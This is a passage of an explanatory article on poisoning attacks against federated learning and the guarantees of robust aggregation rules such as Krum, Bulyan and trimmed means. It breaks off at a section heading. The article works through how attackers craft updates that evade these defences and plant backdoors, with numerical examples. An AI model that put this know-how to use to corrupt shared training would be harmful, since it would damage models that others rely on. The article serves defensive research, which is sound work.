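# Poisoning attacks and provable defences in federated and distributed machine learning

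## Why averaging is vulnerable and what a robustness proof says

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay spread over many devices or organisations. Each participant uses its own data to compute an update to the shared model and sends only that update to a central server, which combines the updates, usually by averaging them. Because the raw data never reach the server, it has no direct way to check the updates, and a participant who sends false ones can ruin the model or plant hidden behaviour in it. Since 2017, researchers have designed rules for combining updates, with mathematical guarantees against dishonest participants, and others have looked for ways around those guarantees.

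### Training by averaging

A model such as a neural network can be treated as a list of d numbers called parameters, where d may be a few thousand or many billions. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are on example data. The gradient is another list of d numbers, one for each parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient lowers the loss, and gradient descent repeats this step many times.

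Engineers speed this up by dividing the data among n machines, which older papers call workers and newer ones clients. In every round the server broadcasts the current parameters, each client computes a gradient on its own share of the data and sends it back as its update, and the server turns the n updates into one by means of an aggregation rule F. Then it takes the step:

new parameters = old parameters − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

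Here Vᵢ is the update from client i and γ is the step size. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues set out the problem in this form in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). At the time, F was almost always the average or a variant of it.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, adapted the scheme from data centres to phones and introduced the term "federated learning". Phones upload slowly, at 1 MB per second or less by their estimate, but have spare computing power. In their algorithm, federated averaging, each phone therefore takes many gradient steps on its own data before sending an update, which amounts to the total change in its parameters. Each round, the server picks a random fraction of the phones and weights each one's result by its share of the training examples. The algorithm cut the number of communication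 rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. It worked even though phone owners type different things and take different photographs, a condition that later papers call heterogeneity. McMahan and colleagues left "clients that never respond or send corrupted updates" out of scope.

In practice, those clients have largely stayed outside the scope. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated learning platforms from industry and universities. All 14 offer federated averaging, and the list shows no security guarantee for 11 of them.

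### Who attacks, and how

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training examples, for instance by changing their labels, but does not control its software, so the client computes its update correctly from the corrupted data. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client itself and sends whatever update does the most damage. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that any defence that holds against arbitrary updates also holds against poisoned data, because poisoned data can harm the shared model only through the update. The survey adds that such a defence may be stricter than necessary when attackers can change only data.

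Attackers also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy across the board, and ordinary performance metrics usually reveal it, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks. A backdoor is designed to avoid detection by these metrics, leaving accuracy normal except on inputs that the attacker has chosen. In the survey's example, the model labels green cars as birds, either when a small visual mark appears in the picture or, in a subtler version, without any mark.

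Most of the theory assumes a very powerful attacker. The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which described unreliable computers as generals, some of them traitors, who must reach a common decision. A Byzantine client may send anything, may know the aggregation rule and every honest update, and may coordinate with other malicious clients. Few real attackers could see so much, but a defence that withstands this attacker also withstands every weaker one. The usual symbols are f for the number of malicious clients and ε for their fraction, f/n, where n is the total number of clients. Chen and colleagues use "Byzantine attack" to mean an untargeted attack, but elsewhere "Byzantine" describes what a client can do rather than the attacker's goal.

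### One client is enough

Take any aggregation rule that is a weighted sum, F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, with no weight equal to zero. Plain averaging is the case where every weight is 1/n. Suppose an attacker controls client n and wants the result to be some vector U. The client sends

Vₙ = (1/λₙ) · (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)

When the server forms the sum, the honest terms cancel and U remains. This completes the proof, which Blanchard and colleagues published together with a proposed remedy, the Krum rule. Adding honest clients does not prevent the attack, because the attacker can simply send a larger vector.

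Suppose ten clients each send the server a value for a single parameter, and the server averages them. Nine honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 9 and average 1. The attacker controls the tenth client and wants the overall average to be −5, so it sends 10 × (−5) − 9 = −59. The total is then −50 and the average is −5. In a model with a million parameters, the attacker repeats this calculation for each one.

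The attacker needs only a rough estimate of the sum of the honest updates, which is 9 in the example. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, note that late in training the honest updates barely change from one round to the next. The attacker can therefore take the shared model's last change, subtract its own contribution, and use the remainder as its estimate. Had it guessed 8 in the example and sent −58, the average would have been −4.9 instead of −5. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues add that the damage may last only a few rounds unless the attacker repeats the attack.

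The server could catch a value of −59 among numbers close to 1 by discarding anything more than 2 away from the median. The attacker can then send −0.9, which passes and lowers the average from 1 to 0.81. This does far less harm per round, but the attacker can repeat it every round and in every parameter. If the server tightens the limit to 0.15, it also discards the honest clients at 0.8 and 1.2, whose data may be unusual.

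NIST observes that most robust aggregation rules try to identify and exclude malicious updates, and that a motivated attacker gets past them by adding the filter's condition to the attack as a constraint. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. The same thing happened on a larger scale in the neighbouring field of evasion attacks, in which someone alters the inputs to a finished model. NIST describes a history of defences that did well against weak attacks until stronger ones broke them, and mentions a single paper in which one group of researchers defeated 13 defences. Experiments only show that a defence withstands the attacks researchers thought to try, so most of the appeal of a theorem is that it covers every vector a client could send.

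### What a guarantee consists of

A robustness theorem guarantees a result if the honest clients meet certain assumptions and the attacker stays within a set limit. Both conditions are necessary.

Robustness proofs usually assume a limit on how many clients the attacker controls. If five of ten clients send 1 and the other five send −1, the messages don't show which five are honest. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats f < n/2 as the limit of what any method can tolerate, where f is the number of clients the attacker controls and n is the total.

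The theorem also has to assume a cap on how far honest updates differ. In the earlier example of ten numbers, the client that sent −59 might be honest and have very strange data. If it is honest, the right answer is −5; if it is malicious, the right answer is 1. Any number the server outputs is wrong by at least 3 in one of the two cases, and replacing −59 with a more extreme value can make the error arbitrarily large. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, call a known upper bound on the honest variance the minimum assumption needed. Real clients' updates may differ by more than the cap, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that the guarantees of robust rules may rest on assumptions about the learning problem "that are often not met".

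The meaning of "provable" varies between papers. A proof may show that the attacker can shift the aggregate by only a limited amount in any one round, that training as a whole converges, or that a particular prediction of the finished model cannot change. A defence can have one of these guarantees without the others.

### The bias in one round

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the updates that the clients would send if all of them were honest. The attacker replaces up to a fraction ε of them, and the server receives the altered collection Y. Choudhary and colleagues define the worst-case bias of a rule F as

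bias = max over Y of ‖F(Y) − (1/n) · (x₁ + … + xₙ)‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary straight-line distance and the maximum runs over every Y that the attacker could produce. Other papers measure the distance from the average of the n − f clients that really are honest. Either way the number records how far the attacker can drag the aggregate from where honest clients would have put it. For plain averaging it is infinite.

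A useful bound expresses the bias as a multiple of the spread among honest updates, which in d dimensions depends on direction. The variance along a direction is the variance of the numbers obtained by projecting each honest update onto it. The covariance matrix Σ encodes this variance for every direction, and its largest eigenvalue, written ‖Σ‖₂, is the maximum variance along any direction. Theorems in this line of work bound the bias by some factor times the square root of ‖Σ‖₂, and better aggregation rules have a smaller factor.

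Not everyone uses that yardstick. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a rule's robustness coefficient κ* as the largest possible value of

(squared distance from F to the honest average) ÷ (average squared distance of honest updates from their own average)

over all inputs and all choices of which n − f clients are the honest ones. Their denominator adds up the variance in all d coordinates, so it can be as much as d times the maximum variance. A bound that looks free of d by this measure may therefore conceal a factor of √d by the other, and comparing theorems across papers takes some care.

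No rule can bring the coefficient to zero. Allouah and colleagues and Bareilles and colleagues both give a lower bound of f/(n − 2f). Suppose there are ten clients, one of them malicious, and nine send 0 while one sends 1. If the nine are the honest clients, they agree perfectly, so a rule with a finite coefficient has to output 0. If the malicious client is instead one of the nine, it has sent the same value as eight honest clients, and the rule still outputs 0 because its inputs are the same. The honest average is then 1/9 and the honest variance 8/81, so the squared error is 1/81, which is one eighth of the variance and exactly f/(n − 2f). With four malicious clients out of ten, the lower bound rises to 2.

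Ideally, a defence would also leave the result unchanged when nobody is attacking. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) includes this in its definition of a robust aggregator. Up to some breakdown point, the expected squared error must be at most a constant times the malicious fraction times a measure of how much the honest updates differ. When the malicious fraction is zero, this bound is zero, so the aggregator must return the exact average.

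### From one round to a trained model

A small bias in each round is of interest mainly for what it implies about the end of training. Allouah and colleagues supply the link. They assume that every client's loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes no faster than L times the distance moved, and that the honest clients' gradients lie on average within a squared distance G² of their mean, whatever the parameters. The server uses a rule with coefficient κ for T rounds, and every honest client computes its gradient on all of its data. The model that comes out then satisfies

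‖gradient of the honest clients' average loss‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4LΔ/T

where Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest attainable one. Longer training shrinks the second term towards zero. It does nothing to the first, which is the lasting price of having malicious clients among honest ones whose data differ. In the case of ten clients and one attacker, κ is at least 1/8, so this bound can never fall below G²/2. Nor is that just a weakness of the method: no algorithm can push the worst-case error below the order of εG².

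Convergence here means only that training reaches a point where the gradient of the honest clients' average loss is small, so small changes to the model would hardly improve that loss. A neural network may have many such points, some much better than others, and the theorem does not determine which one training reaches under attack. It also does not rule out backdoors. If hardly any honest clients hold pictures of green cars, a model that classifies green cars as birds can still have a low average loss and a small gradient on the honest clients' data.

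Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) point out in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* that existing Byzantine-robust methods cannot guarantee that the predicted label of a given test example is unaffected by malicious clients. Their method provides this guarantee by training many models on random subsets of the clients and combining their predictions by vote. A proof of this kind, for one input and a stated number of malicious clients, is called a certificate. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the method reached a certified accuracy of 88 per cent with 20 malicious clients out of 1,000, meaning that for 88 per cent of the test images the label was correct and no attack by 20 clients could have changed it.

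The number of malicious clients that a prediction can withstand varies by input. *FLCert* (2022) calls this number the certified security level and ties it to the margin of the vote, so a prediction on which nearly all the models agree can withstand more malicious clients than one on which they are split. A certified label can still be wrong, because if the system misclassifies an image without any attack, the certificate only guarantees that an attack within the certified level will not change that label.

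## The first provably robust rules, 2017 to 2018

Blanchard and colleagues proved that one malicious client can control any weighted sum of the clients' updates. They then proposed a rule that returns a single client's update and discards the rest, so the difficulty is in choosing that client. They named the rule Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.

A rule that picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others withstands one malicious client but not two. Suppose that eight of ten clients are honest and all send 1, while one attacker sends −89 and a second sends −9. The average of all ten numbers is then −9, and the average is always the point with the smallest sum of squared distances. The second attacker's value scores 7,200 against 8,200 for each honest one, so the server picks −9. If the first attacker sends a more extreme value and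 the second matches the new average, the pair can move the server's choice as far as they like.

Another option is to examine every group of n − f updates and use the one whose updates are closest together. This resists distant vectors much better, but the number of groups grows very quickly. With n = 25 clients, f = 5 of them malicious, there are already 53,130 groups.

### How Krum chooses

Krum borrows from both ideas. It measures distances, but only to an update's nearest neighbours, so a remote vector can't influence anybody else's score. In each round the server does the following:

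1. For each update Vᵢ, it computes the squared distance to every other update.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these. The sum is the client's score.
3. It returns the update with the lowest score, and breaks ties by client number.

The computing time grows as n² · (d + log n), which is practical for large models if there are not too many clients.

In the averaging example, nine honest clients send values between 0.8 and 1.2 and the attacker sends −59. With f = 1, each client's score covers its seven nearest neighbours. A client at 1.0 has two neighbours at distance 0, four at 0.1 and one at 0.2, for a score of 0.08. Clients at 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.12, those at 0.8 and 1.2 score 0.32, and the attacker scores about 25,164. Krum therefore returns 1.0. In this example it would do so whatever the tenth client sent, because any value that scores well must lie in the middle of the honest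 ones, where it improves their scores too.

The general proof must cover the case in which Krum chooses a malicious vector. That vector's score is at least as low as every honest client's, so it is enough to show that honest scores are small. An honest client has n − f − 2 neighbours and therefore f + 1 non-neighbours. At most f clients are malicious, so at least one non-neighbour is honest, and it is farther away than any neighbour. Every malicious neighbour is thus closer than some honest client, so distances between honest clients limit the whole score. The proof also requires the chosen vector to have at least one honest neighbour, which is why Krum requires n > 2f + 2. With 25 clients, it can tolerate up to 11 attackers.

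### The condition on variance

Blanchard and colleagues call the property they prove (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Let g be the true gradient and F the rule's output, with up to f malicious updates among its inputs. The first requirement is that, for some angle α below 90 degrees,

⟨𝔼F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0

The left side is the inner product of the expected output with the true gradient. When it is positive, a small step lowers the loss on average. The second requirement limits the second, third and fourth moments of F in terms of those of an honest update, so that rare, very large steps cannot undo the progress.

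Krum satisfies both if the honest updates are independent draws from one distribution with mean g, and if

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where dσ² is the total variance of an honest update, summed over its d coordinates, and

η² = 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ]

For n = 25 and f = 5, the fraction is (90 + 475)/13, or about 43.5. Adding 20 and doubling gives η² ≈ 126.9. The total variance must be below about 1/127 of the squared gradient norm, so the gradient must be more than 11 standard deviations long. Sin α is the left side of the condition divided by the right. If the gradient is 22.5 standard deviations long, sin α = ½, and the expected output has a component of at least half the gradient's length in the gradient's direction.

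Clients can reduce the variance by using larger batches, since averaging over b examples divides it by b. If the gradient on one example has a standard deviation ten times the length of the true gradient, each client needs a batch of about 12,700 examples. If the true gradient later shrinks by half while the noise stays the same, each client needs about 51,000.

Some of this strictness probably comes from the method of proof. Adding 75 honest clients to a group of 25 that includes five attackers raises η² to 254 and makes the condition twice as hard to meet, but it would be odd if this made Krum itself that much weaker. The proof adds up an error term for every client that Krum might choose, and the sum grows with the number of clients. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) note in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* that the condition is sufficient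 but not necessary. Krum may work when the condition isn't met, but the theorem then doesn't apply.

The theorem about training needs the condition to hold at every point that training might reach, and it concludes that the gradient tends to zero. But if the gradient tends to zero and must always stay above 11 standard deviations, the noise has to vanish as well, and gradients computed on random batches usually stay noisy. *Fall of Empires* (2019), which also presents one of that year's attacks, observes that the better training converges, the less likely the assumption is to hold.

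*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) reports measurements from the first 100 steps of training an image classifier at several batch sizes. MultiKrum, a version of Krum that averages several updates, has about the same requirement as Krum. With 18 clients and five attackers, the standard deviation may be at most 0.08 of the gradient's length. No batch size tested, up to 256, met MultiKrum's requirement. The tightest-group rule, which averages the n − f updates with the smallest diameter, did better. Batches of 32 were enough against one attacker, but batches of 256 were too small against five. The paper describes this as a single small academic set-up, but gradients are normally large in the first 100 steps, so later training is unlikely to look better.

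Many federated systems are also meant to offer differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about a single training example. Clients usually achieve it by adding random noise to their updates. In *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021), Guerraoui and colleagues prove that no aggregation rule can then satisfy the variance condition throughout training, because the added noise does not shrink with the gradient. They also show that even where the gradient is as large as it can be, Krum needs batches that grow at least in proportion to √(n·d), where n is the number of clients and d is the number of parameters. For 25 clients and a million parameters, √(n·d) is 5,000.

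Guerraoui and colleagues also show how to keep part of the guarantee. They require the condition only where the gradient is longer than some threshold, and prove that training then reaches a gradient of roughly that length. For Krum with n = 25 and f = 5, the threshold is about 11 standard deviations of an honest update. The result is not very strong, because with noisy updates the proof stops guaranteeing progress long before an ordinary training run would stop making it.

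By 2021, two new attacks had got past the existing defences. In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021), two of whom had helped design Krum, named the need for low variance relative to the gradient as the main weakness they had identified.

### Medians and trimmed means

Statisticians had long used medians to resist bad data, and the method extends naturally to updates. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two rules that work on one parameter at a time. For each of the d parameters, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values that the clients send. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β of those values and averages the rest.

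The median of the ten numbers, including −59, is 1.0. A trimmed mean with β = 0.1 discards −59 and 1.2 and returns 0.975. If the attacker sends a very large number instead, the trimmed mean becomes 1.025, so a single attacker cannot move it more than 0.025 from the honest average of 1. However, β must be at least as large as the malicious fraction, which the server has to guess.

The theorems here answer a different question from Krum's. Blanchard and colleagues assume that clients can draw fresh random examples for ever, and ask whether training converges. Yin and colleagues give each client a fixed set of s examples and ask how far the trained model ends up from the best one for the whole population. Up to constants, logarithms and factors that depend on d, the error is

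trimmed mean: ε/√s + 1/√(n·s)

median: ε/√s + 1/√(n·s) + 1/s

The term 1/√(n·s) is the ordinary statistical error of a model trained on n · s examples, and ε/√s is the error the attackers add. Suppose ten of 100 clients are malicious and each client has 10,000 examples. Both terms are then 0.001, so the attack reduces accuracy about as much as the limited supply of data does. More honest examples per client shrink both terms, but adding clients while the malicious share stays the same shrinks only 1/√(n·s).

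The median has an extra 1/s term because the server needs the mean, and the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. When a client averages over many examples, the value it sends is close to a symmetric, bell-shaped variable, whose median and mean nearly coincide. Yin and colleagues use this to show that the remaining gap is of order 1/s. Earlier methods of analysis could only show that the median was as accurate as a single honest client, even with no attack. The extra term is harmless when each client has at least about as many examples as there are clients. With 10,000 phones, a tenth of them malicious, and 25 examples on each phone, the extra term is 0.04, twice the attackers' term.

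For strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with one lowest point, no algorithm can have an error of lower order than the trimmed mean's. This result is much more satisfying than Krum's, and it doesn't require comparing the noise with the gradient. But the theorems assume that all clients' examples come from the same distribution. The median also needs gradients with limited variance and skewness, and the trimmed mean needs extreme values to be rare. Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, and for them the theorems only guarantee a small gradient. Yin and colleagues also leave open how the error should depend on d. In a model with a million parameters, a small error in each one can add up to an error a thousand times as large in the whole update.

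The geometric median treats each update as a whole and picks the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the updates. Because the distances are not squared, a remote vector has no more influence than a near one, and attackers who control fewer than half of the clients cannot move the median arbitrarily far. A 2017 method put clients into groups, averaged within each group and took the geometric median of the results. According to Yin and colleagues, its attack term is √ε/√s, which is ten times ε/√s when one client in a hundred is malicious, and one attacker in every group is enough to defeat it. *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (2019) shows that when clients use random batches, the error that remains after long training is proportional to the variation within each honest client's data plus the variation between clients.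 This error disappears only if the honest clients' gradients agree exactly.

### A large change in one coordinate

About a year after Krum's theorem became public, *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed how much an attacker can still do despite the theorem's guarantee. The attack works because the distance between two high-dimensional vectors is a poor measure of how much they differ in any single coordinate.

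Suppose that honest updates vary independently, with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2dσ², since both contain noise. The average of the honest updates has hardly any noise, so its squared distance from each honest update is only about dσ². An attacker can therefore send this average with one parameter shifted by √d · σ, which adds dσ² to the squared distance, and still look no more distant than an honest client. In a model with a million parameters, this shift is 1,000 standard deviations.

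Krum allows slightly more, because the attackers can all send the same vector and serve as one another's neighbours. With n = 25 and f = 5, each attacker has four neighbours at distance zero and 14 honest ones. If the change has size Δ, the attacker's score is about 14 · (dσ² + Δ²), while an honest client's is about 18 · 2dσ². As long as Δ is below about 1.25 · √d · σ, Krum selects the malicious vector and returns it as the whole aggregate.

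None of this contradicts the theorem. Where the variance condition holds, √d · σ is less than 1/11 of the gradient's length, so the change is at most about a ninth of that length and the step still goes downhill on average. Training converges, as the theorem guarantees, but an attacker who pushes on the same parameter round after round can steer it towards a bad model. The measurements suggest that the condition fails most of the time, and the change can then be longer than the gradient. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault demonstrated the attack on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. It worked against Krum, the tightest-group rule and the rule that picks the update closest to all the others.

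### Bulyan

A coordinate-wise median would discard the inflated value at once. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault therefore combined the two kinds of filter in a rule called Bulyan, which works in two stages:

1. The server runs Krum, or another rule of that type, and sets the chosen update aside. It repeats this on the remaining updates until it has selected n − 2f.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

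With 25 clients, five of them attackers, the first stage selects 15 updates. Even if these include all five attackers' updates, the other ten are honest, so the median of every parameter lies within the range of honest values. For each parameter, the second stage averages the five values nearest the median, so a value 1,000 standard deviations away cannot be included.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3. The first stage then leaves at least 2f + 3 updates, so most are honest even if all f malicious updates remain. Bulyan can therefore tolerate only about half as many attackers as Krum. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) compares the theoretical limits of the main rules. The table applies its formulas to 25 clients, where σ is the standard deviation of an honest update in one coordinate.

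| Rule | Malicious clients tolerated out of 25 | Order of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | unlimited |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12 | σ · ε · √d |
| Krum | 11 | σ · n · √d |
| Bulyan | 5 | σ · √d |

Bulyan was designed to remove a factor of √d, but its total error still has one. It stops the attacker from concentrating the error in a few coordinates, because each coordinate of the output stays within ordinary noise of some honest client's value. The attacker can still shift every coordinate by about that much, and a million small shifts add up to a large total error. The 2019 attacks exploited this. Bulyan also has the same variance requirement as Krum, since the two rules have the same constant in Guerraoui and colleagues' analysis.

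In practice, the early rules did rather well against cruder attacks. The survey *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) compares them in an experiment with and without four malicious machines. Without an attack, the median and Krum lost the most accuracy, while Bulyan and the trimmed mean lost very little. Under attack, the median lost the most, followed by the trimmed mean and then Krum, while Bulyan stayed stable, and all four did better than plain averaging. The early rules therefore seem to have been a real improvement over no defence, even where their theorems did not apply.

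### MultiKrum and its two proofs

Krum loses accuracy when there is no attack because the server collects updates from 25 clients and discards 24, which leaves it with the noise of one client instead of the much smaller noise of an average. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) lists this as one of Krum's two main limitations, along with the √d margin. Blanchard and colleagues had suggested MultiKrum as a remedy in 2017, without analysing it. MultiKrum computes the same scores as Krum and averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Krum is the case m = 1, and a common choice for m is n − f.

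MultiKrum soon became more popular than Krum. In February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues published what they describe as the first proof that it is robust. They cite around a dozen papers that prefer MultiKrum to Krum, including some that no longer test Krum.

The claim to be first needs some qualification. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019), in *AGGREGATHOR*, had built MultiKrum and Bulyan into TensorFlow, where the rules added training overheads of 19 and 43 per cent respectively. An appendix gives a proof that MultiKrum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient for every m up to n − f − 2, under a variance condition similar to Krum's. Bareilles and colleagues cite the paper only as an example of MultiKrum's use.

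The 2019 proof follows Krum's argument closely, but one of its assumptions may not hold when the rule chooses m updates instead of one. The proof assumes that if the worst-scoring of the chosen updates is malicious, its score is no higher than any honest client's. This is true for Krum, which chooses only the update with the lowest score, but the last of m choices may well score higher than honest clients chosen before it. The derivation also gives a different constant from the one stated, dividing by n − 2f − 2 instead of m. With 25 clients, five attackers and m = 18, the stated version gives η² ≈ 103 and the derived one 127. The argument could perhaps be repaired, but as printed it doesn't establish the result.

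Bareilles and colleagues prove something of a different type. They place no condition on the gradient and make no assumption about how the honest updates arise. What they limit is the robustness coefficient κ*, the worst-case squared error relative to the honest variance. For MultiKrum with m = n − f, the upper bound is

κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · [ ( √(n − 2f) + √(2f) ) / √(n − f) + f/(n − f) ]²

For n = 25 and f = 5, this comes to about 4.4. The corresponding bound for Krum is (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f), or about 7.8, slightly better than the 8.0 that Allouah and colleagues had proved in 2023.

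The proof is short. The chosen updates have the lowest scores, so their average score cannot exceed the average score of the honest clients, which is at most twice the honest variance. Any update with a low score must also be near the honest average, because at least n − 2f of its n − f nearest neighbours (counting itself) are honest. MultiKrum improves on Krum because at most f of the updates it averages are malicious.

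Lower bounds limit how far the analysis can be improved. In one example, two of ten clients are malicious. Six honest clients send 0 and two send −1, so the honest average is −0.25. Both attackers send 0.999, which puts them slightly closer to the six clients at 0 than the two honest clients at −1 are. MultiKrum with m = 8 therefore drops those two honest clients and keeps both attackers. Its output is about 0.25, giving a squared error of about 0.25. The ratio of this error to the honest variance of 0.1875 is 4/3, four times the minimum for any rule. In general, this construction gives a ratio of 4f/(n − 2f) whenever n > 3f. With 25 clients and five attackers, the true coefficient is therefore between 1.3 and 4.4 for MultiKrum, and between 1.5 and 7.8 for Krum.

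In practice, noisy gradients no longer void the guarantee. In the convergence theorem of Allouah and colleagues, a coefficient of 4.4 leads to a lasting error of up to about 18 times G², the cap on how far honest gradients differ on average. This bound can be poor when clients' data differ a lot, but it loosens gradually, whereas Krum's original theorem guarantees nothing once the variance passes 1/127 of the squared gradient.

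The new bound doesn't exclude the 2018 attack. It measures error against the honest variance summed over all d coordinates, and a change of √d · σ in one parameter has a square equal to that sum. With m = 20, MultiKrum dilutes the change to about a quarter if it selects all five attackers, which still leaves some 300 standard deviations in a model with a million parameters. The bound is also loose when there are few attackers. With f = 0 and m = n, MultiKrum is the average and makes no error, but the formula gives 1.

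## Attacks that hide inside honest variation, 2019 to 2021

The early robust rules limit the influence of updates far from the rest, and their designers had mostly tested them against attackers who sent such updates. In 2019, two groups showed that an attacker can be more effective by sending updates close to the honest ones. Honest updates vary because clients compute them on different random batches, so a malicious update within that spread looks like an honest one. If all the malicious clients shift their updates in the same direction in every round, the shifts add up, while the honest noise largely cancels.

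### How far an attacker can shift each parameter

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, measured in standard deviations how far a malicious value can move from the honest mean while staying within honest variation. For each parameter, the attacker calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values. Every malicious client then sends μ + zσ (or μ − zσ), using the largest z for which the malicious value still becomes the median.

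Suppose that 24 of 50 clients are malicious. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest clients to lie beyond them. In sorted order there are then 24 honest values, 24 malicious ones and two more honest ones. The 25th and 26th values determine the median, and both are malicious. To get this order, the attackers need 24 of the 26 honest values, or 92.3 per cent, to fall below theirs. In a normal distribution, 92.3 per cent of values lie below 1.43 standard deviations, so z is about 1.4. In general, with Φ(z) for the share of a normal distribution below z,

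Φ(z) = (n − f − h) / (n − f), where h = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

and h is the number of honest clients the attackers need beyond them.

The preprint gives z = 1.75 for this example because it divides by all 50 clients instead of the 26 honest ones. At 1.75, on average only about one honest client would lie beyond the attackers. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, suggested the corrected formula, and *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) uses it.

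The attackers can estimate μ and σ without seeing the honest clients' updates, by computing honest updates on their own clients' data. This works if all clients' data come from the same distribution.

A shift of one standard deviation is unremarkable in any single parameter, but across a million parameters it adds up to a vector 1,000 standard deviations long. The 2018 attack on Krum put a change of the same total length into one parameter, which Bulyan's second stage would remove. Bulyan doesn't remove the spread-out shift because no single value is unusual. Krum also fails to filter out the malicious updates. If the noise is independent across parameters, the squared distance from an update shifted by z standard deviations to an honest one is (1 + z²) · dσ², compared with 2dσ² between two honest updates. At z = 1 the two distances are equal, and the malicious updates are also at distance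 zero from one another.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 clients. On CIFAR-10, a fifth of the clients were malicious and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The model reached 59.6 per cent accuracy without an attack. Under attack, accuracy fell to roughly 20 per cent with Krum, 29 per cent with Bulyan and 33 per cent with a trimmed mean, which are relative drops of 66, 52 and 45 per cent. With Krum, accuracy fell by a third even when only 5 per cent of clients were malicious.

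Plain averaging did best, losing 28 per cent. If a fifth of the clients shift their updates by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations, whereas Krum can return a malicious update unchanged. The server still can't rely on averaging, because a single client can defeat it.

The formula only partly explains these results. With 12 malicious clients out of 51, the attackers need 14 of the 39 honest clients to have values further from the mean than theirs in the same direction, which gives z ≈ 0.36. The experiments used z values of 1 and 1.5, which are too large for the attackers' value to become the median of all 51 clients, although it still shifts a trimmed mean. In Bulyan's second stage, where attackers may make up 12 of 27 clients, the formula gives a maximum z of about 1.1. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that the paper did not state whether the attackers in the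 experiments used only their own data.

Smaller shifts were enough to plant a backdoor. With z = 0.2 and 12 malicious clients, the attackers trained the model to assign one fixed label to any picture with a bright square in its corner. Under the three robust rules, the CIFAR-10 model mislabelled between 81 and 95 per cent of the marked pictures, while its normal accuracy fell from 59.6 per cent to between 52 and 56 per cent. Under averaging, the backdoor worked on only 7 per cent of them.

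### A failed assumption or a weak guarantee

The attack succeeded against Krum because the noise in honest updates was much larger than Krum's theorem allows. With 51 clients and 12 attackers, the theorem's variance condition requires the gradient to be more than 23 times as long as the typical noise in an honest update. If this condition held, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in every parameter would be at most about 6 per cent of the gradient's length, far too little to ruin training.

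One reviewer asked whether the paper's message, "outside their working hypothesis, mainstream defense mechanisms do not work", was a tautology. In a sense it was, but a defence is not much use if its hypothesis fails on MNIST, one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. The published abstract of *A Little Is Enough* states that the variance is high enough for the attack even on MNIST. The NeurIPS (2019) meta-review called the attack a useful contribution but noted that some of the defences might still be robust in their original setting.

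The trimmed mean has no such condition, but its guarantee was mostly too weak to help here. Its theorem allows an error proportional to the noise and to the fraction of malicious clients. Yin and colleagues had left open how that error grows with the number of parameters, and this attack shifts all of them at once. The theorem also assumes that each client computes every gradient from all its training examples, about 1,180 when MNIST is divided among 51 clients. Baruch and colleagues used batches of 83, which makes the noise nearly four times as large.

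A second reviewer fairly objected that not all existing defences assume harmful updates must lie far from honest ones. Draco, a 2018 method, has clients compute redundant gradients so that the server can correct false ones without assuming anything about the attack. But *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* points out that such methods need control over the clients, as in a data centre. They do not suit federated learning, where each client's data stay private.

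### Reversing the direction of a step

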